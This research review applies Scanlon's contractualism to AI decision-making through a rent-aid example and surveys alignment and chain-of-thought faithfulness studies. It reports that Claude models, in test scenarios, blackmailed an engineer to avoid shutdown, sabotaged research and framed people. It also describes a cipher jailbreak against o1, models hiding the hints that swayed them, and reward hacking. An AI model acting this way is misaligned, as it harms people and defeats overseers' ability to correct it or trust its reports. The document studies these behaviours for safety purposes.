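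A veto is a rough substitute for Scanlon's test. On his view, an objection succeeds only if it is strong enough given what everyone else would lose, whereas a veto would let a copyright holder with a trivial complaint block something very valuable. To train on reasonable rejection, developers would need to record who objected, how much each objector stood to lose, and what the alternatives were.

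### Bargaining for mutual benefit

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in more detail how a system should reason. They think that everyone affected by a decision would ideally meet and negotiate, but that this usually takes too much time and effort. A system should therefore use less demanding approximations, such as simulating the negotiation, asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or following a rule that summarises earlier agreements. It should save the more demanding methods for unusual, high-stakes cases. They argue that people already treat rules in this way. A sign may say "emergency vehicles only", but most of us would accept that a car carrying urgently needed medical staff can pass.

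They depart from Scanlon in what they take the negotiation to be for. They assume that its aim is mutual benefit, meaning that everyone ends up better off than under their best alternative to an agreement. One way to measure this, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, is to multiply everybody's gains together:

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ

Here Δ*u*ᵢ is what person *i* gains compared with having no agreement. The system should choose the method of reasoning that gives the highest expected product of these gains, after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

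In the rent fund case, rule A scores far higher on this measure. If nobody gets any money without an agreement, rule A's score is a hundred 3s multiplied together. Rule B scores zero, because 95 people gain nothing and a product with a zero in it is zero. It would still score zero if the money saved the five tenants' lives. The measure suits agreements from which everyone can gain, such as a deal between neighbours. But in many decisions that call for justification, including how to share out too little money, someone has to lose.

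Philosophers usually call theories of mutual advantage contractarian and trace them to Hobbes, whereas contractualists begin from people's equal moral status. In a bargain, someone who can manage without a deal tends to get better terms than someone who can't, so tenants about to lose their homes bargain from a very weak position. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reasonable rejection could replace mutual benefit, and they think much of their account would survive. This seems right about the idea of choosing between quick and slow methods, which doesn't depend on what the methods aim at.

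Their experiment tested prompts and involved no training. With help from one of the models they later tested, they wrote 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one story, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research colleague whom nobody can reach. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. The researchers decided that the correct choice was to break the rule in every hard case and to follow it in every easy one.

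They gave these stories to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. One prompt asked only for a moral judgment. The others told the model to apply obvious rules, simulate a negotiation, or choose between those two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

- Models that applied rules did very well on the easy cases and used little text, but they got many hard cases wrong.
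- Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right, and they used the most text on easy and hard cases alike.
- Models that chose their own method came in between on both accuracy and length. Choosing helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

The experiment shows that models can follow these instructions and that more reasoning can help when a rule fits badly. But it is weak evidence that simulated negotiation finds the morally right answer, because the researchers defined the right answer as the one that produces mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told the model to maximise mutual benefit.

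The prompt also told the model to assume that its answer would set no precedent and to ignore prior assumptions about rights. Scanlon would object to both instructions. People who keep files on a shared drive want to be sure that an agent won't open their files whenever it calculates that they would have agreed. An agent that considers each case alone gives no weight to that assurance, just as the security of Grey's organs gets no weight in Parfit's example.

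Levine, Nick Chater and colleagues first developed the framework as a theory of how people make moral judgments. Their main article on it drew 27 commentaries in 2026. In one of these, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who had both worked on the alignment proposal, suggest modifying the framework to centre on impartial deliberation. That would bring it closer to Scanlon's view, because someone deliberating impartially has no reason to hold a tenant's weak bargaining position against her.

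### A secret cigarette

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, stay nearer to Scanlon's original test. Their framework builds formal arguments for and against an action, each resting on one person's reason, and compares the strength of those reasons without adding them up. They illustrate it with a household robot or assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now talking to the smoker's partner and has to decide whether to mention it. The calculation goes as follows:

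1. Each person gives a weight to each value that the information affects. The smoker gives privacy 3 and autonomy 2, while the partner gives privacy 1 and autonomy 2.
2. The framework discards any weight below a threshold, here 2, so the partner's concern for privacy drops out.
3. The information is about the smoker and would go to somebody else, which produces an argument from privacy against telling. The smoker's consent would defeat this argument, but the smoker hasn't consented.
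4. The partner would receive the information and could make better-informed choices with it, which produces an argument from autonomy in favour of telling. The smoker already has the information, so the smoker's own weight for autonomy produces no argument.
5. The argument from privacy has weight 3 and the argument from autonomy has weight 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

Anyone who reads this calculation can see which consideration decided the matter, which is an advantage over a neural network that has simply learned to keep secrets. If the partner objects, they can dispute a particular step, for instance by saying that the smoker has asthma and the calculation ignored health.

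The numerical weights are harder to defend. If the partner had given autonomy a weight of 4, the assistant would have told. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recognise that people could manipulate the result this way, and that the link between a heavier weight and a reasonable rejection is only informal. They expect that in practice designers will set the weights or a system will infer them from context.

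Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic would help here. If the city asked applicants how much a secure home mattered to them, it would reward whoever said it mattered most. The city should instead ask how much a secure home matters to people in that position, and answer with evidence about how eviction affects them.

### Does "reasonable" already contain the answer?

The standard criticism of Scanlon's test is that we can't use it unless we already know what is wrong. If I can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrong actions, then I have to identify the wrong actions first, and the test adds nothing. Contractualists reply that "it's wrong" is not an admissible objection to a principle. An objection has to describe what the principle does to somebody, and wrongness is the result of comparing such objections.

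Scanlon adds that "reasonable" need not be a moral word. We can call someone unreasonable for disbelieving clear evidence without criticising their morals. What you can reasonably reject depends similarly on which reasons count and how important they are. He admits that his theory builds moral content into both judgments, since it requires us to consider everyone's personal reasons and to treat similar reasons as equally important. He also admits that judgments about whether a reason is sufficient can be less clear than the moral conclusions they are supposed to explain. For example, almost everyone is sure that Grey may keep his organ, but far fewer could say how strong White's reasons are.

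A rule that refuses people who have applied before is a good test case. The money would go to another applicant, who may need it just as much as Dana, so the size of her loss isn't enough for her to reject the rule. Her best objection is that having applied before is a bad reason to refuse someone, since people often reapply because their troubles have lasted. This objection is admissible because it is about how the rule treats her. But to agree that the reason is bad, we already need a view about what the fund is for. The justifiability test makes her objection more precise, but it relies on some moral judgment made beforehand.

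This matters less to a city than to a philosopher who wants to explain what wrongness is. Engineers can use a test that relies on some moral judgments, as long as they know which ones. It would be risky to ask a model only whether anyone could reasonably reject a decision and reward it for a confident "no", because the model would have to rely on whatever view of reasonableness it had picked up from its earlier training. It would be safer to require the model to name the position with the strongest objection, the alternative rule, and what people would lose under each rule. Officials and tenants could then dispute each claim separately.

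### Imagined tenants and real ones

A model can simulate a negotiation for every application, though no council could hold that many in person. But the simulated tenants have only the knowledge and wishes that the model attributes to them. In the experiment by Levine and colleagues, the negotiation prompt told the model to imagine everyone present, even when some people were absent in the story. The absent colleague can therefore "agree" that the agent should open his file. The simulation may be good evidence of what he would want, but it does not waive his right to be asked, as real agreement would.

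Scanlon thinks morality rests on the reasons people have, not on any real or imagined agreement, and he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests a contract. A model that applied his test would not need to predict what Dana would say. That is an advantage because people's reactions can mislead. A tenant who is used to refusals may accept an unfair one without protest, and another may object furiously to a fair one.

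The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory is otherwise close to Scanlon's, insists on actual discussion. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a practical discourse, and that nobody can settle this by reflecting alone. People need to take part themselves, partly because even well-meaning others are likely to distort their interests. Scanlon replies that theories of this kind rest in the end on claims about reasons much like his own.

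They can both be right, because Scanlon describes what makes a decision justifiable and Habermas's point is about how we could find out. Even if tenants' reasons settle the matter, somebody has to learn what those reasons are. A simulation is a poor way to learn them if the same model makes the decision and plays the tenants. If it underestimates how hard it is to find a new school after an eviction, it will make that mistake in both roles, so the imagined tenants will not correct it. Levine and colleagues themselves place real negotiation closest to the ideal, and they leave open when a system should go back to real people.

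The same gap exists in ordinary training, because the people who rate a model's outputs are rarely the people its decisions affect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a model that learns from their ratings is almost certain to cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it. Where people disagree sharply, developers could even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

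This works better for offensive language than for rent aid. Someone who rates an insult gains nothing from her answer, but every applicant to the fund wants the money. If all 100 decided, they would probably choose rule A, and if only the five decided, they would choose rule B, whatever the merits of either. The city can avoid this by asking tenants what they know. People who have been through an eviction can say what €6,000 would have been worth to them and what losing their home cost them later, and the comparison between the rules depends heavily on those figures. People who gain nothing from the choice and have to answer to tenants for it, such as the council, should then choose between the rules.

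## Does teaching a model reasons change how it behaves?

Once the council has chosen a rule, the contractor has to teach it to the system. The contractor could train the system on several thousand old files, each with the decision an official approved, but the system may then make mistakes on cases unlike those in the files. Suppose a tenant's payslips put him over the income limit, but his employer has gone bankrupt and hasn't paid him for two months. If the system has only learned to compare payslips with the limit, it will refuse him.

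The contractor could also teach the system the reason for the limit, which is to get the money to the poorest households. That reason covers the unpaid worker even though no example does. The old decisions fit two rules equally well, one based on payslips and one based on the money a household really has, and the reason supports the second. The main argument for training a model to learn from reasons is that it should then behave better in situations its training did not include.

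### Learning a policy by heart

An early method taught models the text of rules, though not necessarily the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models to follow its safety policies. In earlier methods, developers used written policies only to label or score answers, so the model had to infer the policy from the labels. Deliberative alignment works as follows:

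1. Engineers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it requests along with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. A second model, which can see the policy, grades the results. The engineers discard the poor ones and delete the policy from the rest.
4. They train the first model on what remains. It now sees only the request, so it has to learn to recall the policy and reason from it.
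5. They train it further by reward, with the same grader providing the scores.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a porn site without being traced by the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted such attempts to get around its safety training far better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while also being more willing to answer harmless requests. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in other ways, including its general ability to reason before answering, so this comparison doesn't show how much the policy training contributed.

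A model can also know a policy perfectly without knowing its purpose. If the city's written rule said "income as shown on payslips", a system trained this way might recite the rule and refuse the unpaid worker.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested a version of deliberative alignment on six small open models. Seven stronger models wrote the policy-based reasoning, and the small models learned to imitate it. The small models picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning about the request. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first produced a harmful answer, more than half of the eight were safe.

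The harmful answers seemed to be left over from before the safety training. The models' internal processing was more like the original model's when they gave harmful answers than when they gave safe ones. Choosing whichever of the eight answers had processing least like the original's cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. These models were much smaller than o1 and copied other models' reasoning, so the result may not apply to the systems OpenAI trained. But it shows that a model can learn to write policy-based reasoning without reliably acting on it.

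### Rules with their reasons attached

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long document that explains its rules as well as stating them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they generally prefer cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, and that they try to explain the rules they do impose. They accept that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that the rules were not written for, and a model that follows them rigidly may then defeat their purpose. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to write the rules itself.

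They give two reasons for this approach. One is that Claude is capable enough to use judgment, as an experienced professional does. The other is that unexplained rules tend to generalise badly, because narrow training can change a model's broader picture of itself. Suppose developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this would not help them. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and then act that way in other situations.

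Explaining a rule also creates a risk, because someone who can argue against the reason may persuade the model to break the rule. Askell and colleagues therefore want a few commitments to hold even if Claude finds the arguments against them convincing. These include a short list of absolute prohibitions and a requirement not to undermine legitimate human oversight. They explain these commitments and hope Claude agrees with them, but don't want its conduct to depend on that. A city might similarly explain its income limit to the system but forbid it to release money to anyone who doesn't meet the limit, even if they argue well.

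### Dilemmas, documents and stories

The most detailed test of whether explanations help also comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a fault the company had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model working on its own with access to email and other tools sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect itself or its goal. In one, it learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. The researchers measured how often a model committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

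The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses by instructing the model to think carefully about values such as honesty and respect for rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved correctly in both sets of examples, but in the second it discussed its ethical obligations more fully.

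In a third set of conversations, a person, rather than the model, faced a dilemma. The person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asked whether automatic defences should be able to act more widely without human approval.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
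|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct and fuller ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also carried over better to a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall and training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misconduct. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic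 trained with the newer methods.

The researchers also trained models on documents before any training on conversations. Some documents were imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behaved well. Training on a large mixture of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the documents targeted the test scenarios. In a separate experiment on a smaller class of model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

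Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The results are impressive, and the audits make it unlikely that the models had merely learned to pass the main tests. But the experiments did not compare training with reasons to training without them, because even in the weaker set of scenarios the model gave some explanation of its choice. In one sample response, it declines to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The stronger set contained more and better reasoning, but it may also have been better in other ways.

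The advice conversations raise the same difficulty. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. A model trained on the unrevised drafts had a misconduct rate of 19%, not far below the 22% of the model with no added training. Those drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so most of the benefit depended on how good the advice was. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewriting improved the reasons, the recommendations or the tone.

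### When the effect stays narrow

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result from an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well in difficult situations, and another on the same number about AI systems that chose badly. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

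On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the third. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, while the copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test. When the copies acted as agents, they no longer differed on average.

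If documents that justify good choices and documents that justify bad ones improve behaviour about equally, the justifications probably did not cause the improvement. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made AI misconduct more salient to the model. Kutasov and colleagues did not make this comparison, so part of the improvement they found could have the same cause. But the two experiments differ in important ways. Anthropic's documents described a whole character and the principles behind it, and its models also had training aimed at avoiding harm, which may have built on what the documents taught. OpenAI left that training out to isolate the effect of the documents.

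By the end of 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were also cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, since one training method can generalize better than another and still not generalize far. But it is a reason not to assume that a model which has learned the reasons for a rule will apply them wherever they are relevant.

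### The same rule for different reasons

If a model behaves better in new situations after learning reasons, it may be acting on those reasons, or the training may have taught it a broader pattern, such as responding as a conscientious character would.

Several of Kutasov and colleagues' findings fit the second explanation at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the reasons against sabotage were the same. Adding stories about AI characters with healthy psychological habits reduced blackmail, though many of the stories described only ordinary difficult conversations. The advice conversations are better evidence for the first explanation, because the model applied the advice it had given others to its own conduct. But those conversations involved the same kind of temptation as the tests, so a general habit of respecting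 norms and oversight would also produce this result.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching the same rule for different reasons. The city's contractor would train three copies of a model on the same files, with the same approved decisions, and give each copy a different set of documents of equal length and quality:

- The first set explains that the income limit exists so that the money reaches the poorest households.
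- The second explains that a national grant pays for the fund, and its terms forbid payments to anyone whose payslips are over the limit.
- The third discusses fairness and care for tenants just as thoughtfully, but never explains the limit.

All three copies would then decide new cases in which the first two reasons conflict. The unpaid worker should get help if the limit exists to protect the poorest, but not if the grant forbids it. If the first copy usually paid people like him and the second usually refused them, the content of the reasons would be affecting their decisions. If all three copies became equally generous, or equally quick to refer hard cases to an official, they would have learned a general pattern from the documents.

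The contractor should avoid repeating the documents' wording in the test cases, since a model might only have learned to associate certain phrases with certain decisions. It should also run counterfactual tests, such as checking that the first copy goes back to refusing the worker if the bankrupt employer's administrator pays the missing wages in full. A copy that passed many such tests would be acting on the reason, at least in Baum and colleagues' thin sense, though it might still give a different reason in its letters.

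Generally good conduct would also be valuable to the city, and tenants might rarely notice the difference. The difference would matter in unusual cases, where a system with kind habits but no grasp of the limit's purpose might pay the wrong people.

### Reasons meant for the model

Askell and colleagues say that Claude is the primary audience of the constitution, though Anthropic has published it. Some of its reasons would be odd to give to the people a decision affects. For instance, the argument about professional help is partly about what a rule might do to Claude's character. If a woman who has just lost her husband asks why the model sent her to a therapist, she needs a reason that concerns her.

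Developers judge teaching material by how the model behaves afterwards, so the material can succeed without justifying anything. Training on fictional stories reduced blackmail by models in Anthropic's experiments, but a story would not justify the city's income limit to Dana. The council would owe her a sound argument for the limit even if training a model on that argument had little effect on its behavior.

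The constitution also says that Claude should respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without requiring justification. An operator is a business or public body that builds a service on the model. If the city built its system on Claude, the model would normally apply a reasonable income limit even if the council had not explained it. That is sensible for a system that works for the city, but Dana has not agreed to accept the limit without an explanation.

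## Can a model be trained to state the reasons it acts on?

Suppose the contractor has taught Dana's system why the income limit exists, and the system now decides most cases well. Its letters could still misstate why it decided them, because training that improves decisions may never compare those decisions with the reasons the system gives. A tenant who plans to appeal or reapply needs the reason the system acted on. To provide it reliably, the city has to measure how often the system's stated reasons match the ones it acted on, and then train it to make them match more often.

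Nobody can simply look up the reason a model acted on and compare it with the letter, so researchers supply a reason themselves and check whether the model reports it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", when B is wrong. If the model answers C without the cue and B with it, the cue probably changed the answer. They then read the model's chain of thought, which is unfaithful if it gives a scientific argument for B and never mentions the professor.

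Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 by biasing models with suggested answers and with worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention what had shifted them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks, and Šekrst notes in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models.

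These experiments measure different things. Dana's system might settle on a refusal because of her income before it writes anything, and then write four lines about her income. Lanham's test would show that those lines did not affect the decision, even though they name the right factor. The cue test is closer to what Dana needs because it checks whether the stated reasons include what influenced the decision.

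In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Rewarding correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

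Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from nine developers. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, including those without hints. The hints moved the model to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted very little of the difference.

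The results also depended heavily on the judge. Young ran a second check that searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
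| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any matching reference to the professor, while the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on him. A model can write that a professor favours B and that it will solve the problem itself, then argue for B. Whether that counts as an admission depends on the definition, and the choice of definition changes the measured admission rate for the professor hint by more than 40 percentage points.

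For the same reason, we can't conclude much from comparing studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even at the higher figure, R1 failed to acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it mattered.

### The reasoning and the letter

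Dana receives a letter but not the chain of thought, which stays on the city's server. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% had them in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained hint words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did.

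The word search probably exaggerates the gap for some hints. Its list includes common words like "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by chance in several thousand tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. But the gap was also large for hints about unauthorised access, where the list contained words like "stolen" and "leaked" that rarely appear by chance. An official who read the system's reasoning would therefore learn some, but not all, of what the letter leaves out.

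The city could try telling the system to be open. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this in 9,154 trials on 11 models that were leading in December 2025. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. This rate covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and had nothing to disclose, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

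Ordering models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but the models also reported hints in 68.2% of a set of trials that contained none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they followed misleading hints more often.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. He concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion is too strong because the question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading it, and its answer is weak evidence of what influenced it the first time.

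### Counting false confessions

A system that blamed Dana's earlier applications in every letter would never fail to report their influence, but it would also blame them when they had no influence, so its letters would be useless. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore use a score that counts both kinds of error.

Suppose an auditor takes 200 refusals of people who had applied before, deletes the earlier applications from each file and runs it again. In 100 cases the decision changes, so the earlier applications made the difference, but only 25 of those letters mention them. In the other 100 cases the decision stays the same, and 95 letters correctly leave them out. Recall is the share of influenced cases that the letters report, which is 0.25. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced cases in which the letters make no false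 report, which is 0.95. The score, known as the G-mean, is the square root of recall times specificity:

√(0.25 × 0.95) = √0.2375 ≈ 0.49

A system would score 0 if it never mentioned earlier applications or always did. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, because if earlier applications had decided only 10 of the 200 refusals, a system that never mentioned them would be right 95% of the time.

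### Causes nobody planted

Cue tests work because the researchers know what to look for, which is usually not the case with real decisions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated procedure to search for unexpected causes. It runs a model many times on requests from real users, and an investigating model picks out odd behaviour. The investigating model then tests 5 to 15 edits to the request, one at a time, and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

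In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program that generated random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said that a certain function would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Researchers would be unlikely to think of planting this cue, so a test that used professors and answer keys as cues would have missed it.

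Other causes are general habits. When a user asked a model to convert some code to the programming language MATLAB, it replaced the user's data with a sine wave because it had a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. Dana's system could have learned from old cases to doubt applicants with irregular working hours. An auditor might need to compare many files to notice this habit, because Dana's file would show only her hours. Cue tests also mostly use questions that have one right answer, unlike moral dilemmas.

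An investigation of this sort costs about $1 to $2, so a city could afford to run one on a sample of refusals. Reading the model's internal activity is not yet a substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools that read another model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits would change that model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone.

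### Rewarding reasons that predict

A stated reason implies something about other cases. If Dana's letter says that her income led to the refusal, we would expect the system to refuse her again after someone deleted her earlier applications. Counterfactual Simulation Training, the method that Hase and Potts propose, rewards reasoning that leads a reader to correct predictions of this kind. It has five steps:

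1. The researchers prepare pairs of inputs. In the simpler version, one question contains a cue and the other is the same question without it. In the general version, a model writes a related question, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.
2. The model answers both questions, and the researchers keep its reasoning on the first.
3. A second model, the simulator, sees the first question with the reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model will answer to the second question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.
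4. The original model rewrites its unfaithful reasoning. With cues, the new version says outright that the cue influenced the answer. The simulator tests each attempt, and the model gets up to ten.
5. The researchers train the model on the faithful and unfaithful examples, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

Training in the last step consists of reducing a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −*R* log *p*(good) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(bad) + ε)

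*p*(good) is the probability the model assigns to a faithful piece of reasoning and its answer, and *p*(bad) is the probability it assigns to an unfaithful one. Minimizing *L* raises *p*(good) and lowers *p*(bad). The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, and the factor 0.4 makes the unfaithful examples count for less. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

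The method produced a gain of 35 points on questions with cues. In one set of questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, gpt-oss-120b mentioned decisive cues 12% of the time before training and 87% of the time afterward. The trained model falsely attributed its answer to a cue in fewer than 3% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. The improvement extended to cues that the training had not included, and it was far larger than any the researchers achieved by instructing models to be faithful, even when the instructions described the test.

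On general questions the gain was only 2 points. For two of the four sets of questions, that gain came entirely from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and the reasoning added nothing. The difference makes sense because making reasoning faithful about a cue often takes only one added sentence, and nearly all of those rewrites succeeded. To help someone predict the model's answer to a different question about gases, the reasoning has to convey how the model approaches the subject, and at best 70% to 80% of those rewrites worked. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and saw no transfer between them.

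The method also largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. In an experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts link this to older evidence that language models handle negation badly. Every question had only two options, so a cue against one was in effect a cue for the other, and a model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have reported both kinds of cue. This model seems to have learned something narrower. That would be a serious weakness in Dana's system, because most of the factors that matter in a refusal count against the applicant.

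### Training under a faulty reward

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also rewrote reasoning to include what it had left out, and that was tested under harsher conditions. The researchers collected cases in which a cue had changed the answer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but had not appeared in its reasoning. A stronger model edited the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and the researchers trained Llama to imitate the edited version. They call this verbalisation fine-tuning.

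They then trained the model further with a faulty reward function, which rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Exploiting such a fault is called reward hacking. For comparison, they used the same reward function to train a copy with no earlier training and a copy they had taught to ignore cues. All three learned to follow the cues almost every time. The table gives the results for cues not included in the earlier training.

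| Training before the faulty reward | Mentions the cue when it follows it | Follows the cue without mentioning it, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Teaching it to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |

Teaching the model to ignore cues worked well at first, but training with the faulty reward undid it. Verbalisation fine-tuning raised the share of responses that mentioned the cue from 8% to 43%, and training with the faulty reward then raised it to 94%. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already discusses cues can learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly.

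By the end, however, the model was mentioning cues in almost every response. That was appropriate in an experiment where the cue almost always decided the answer, but it would produce false reports where cues had less influence. When Hase and Potts compared the two methods on their own test, verbalisation fine-tuning raised the G-mean by 5 points and their method raised it by 27.

Developers can also keep the reward the same and change how training connects the reasoning to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) takes this approach and reports that it makes models' use of shortcuts more visible in their reasoning, whereas ordinary reward training can leave the shortcuts unstated.

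### Knowing the reason and volunteering it

A model might be able to tell what influenced it and still not say so. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found this in two small models. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the answer switches from helpfulness to credit, a faithful explanation should mention that he did it secretly.

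The researchers trained one set of models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed the answer. They trained another set by rewarding explanations that mentioned the word when it had changed the answer and left it out when it had not. The word changed the answer in exactly half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time. The researchers scored both sets by the correlation between the models' reports and the word's actual influence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are unrelated.

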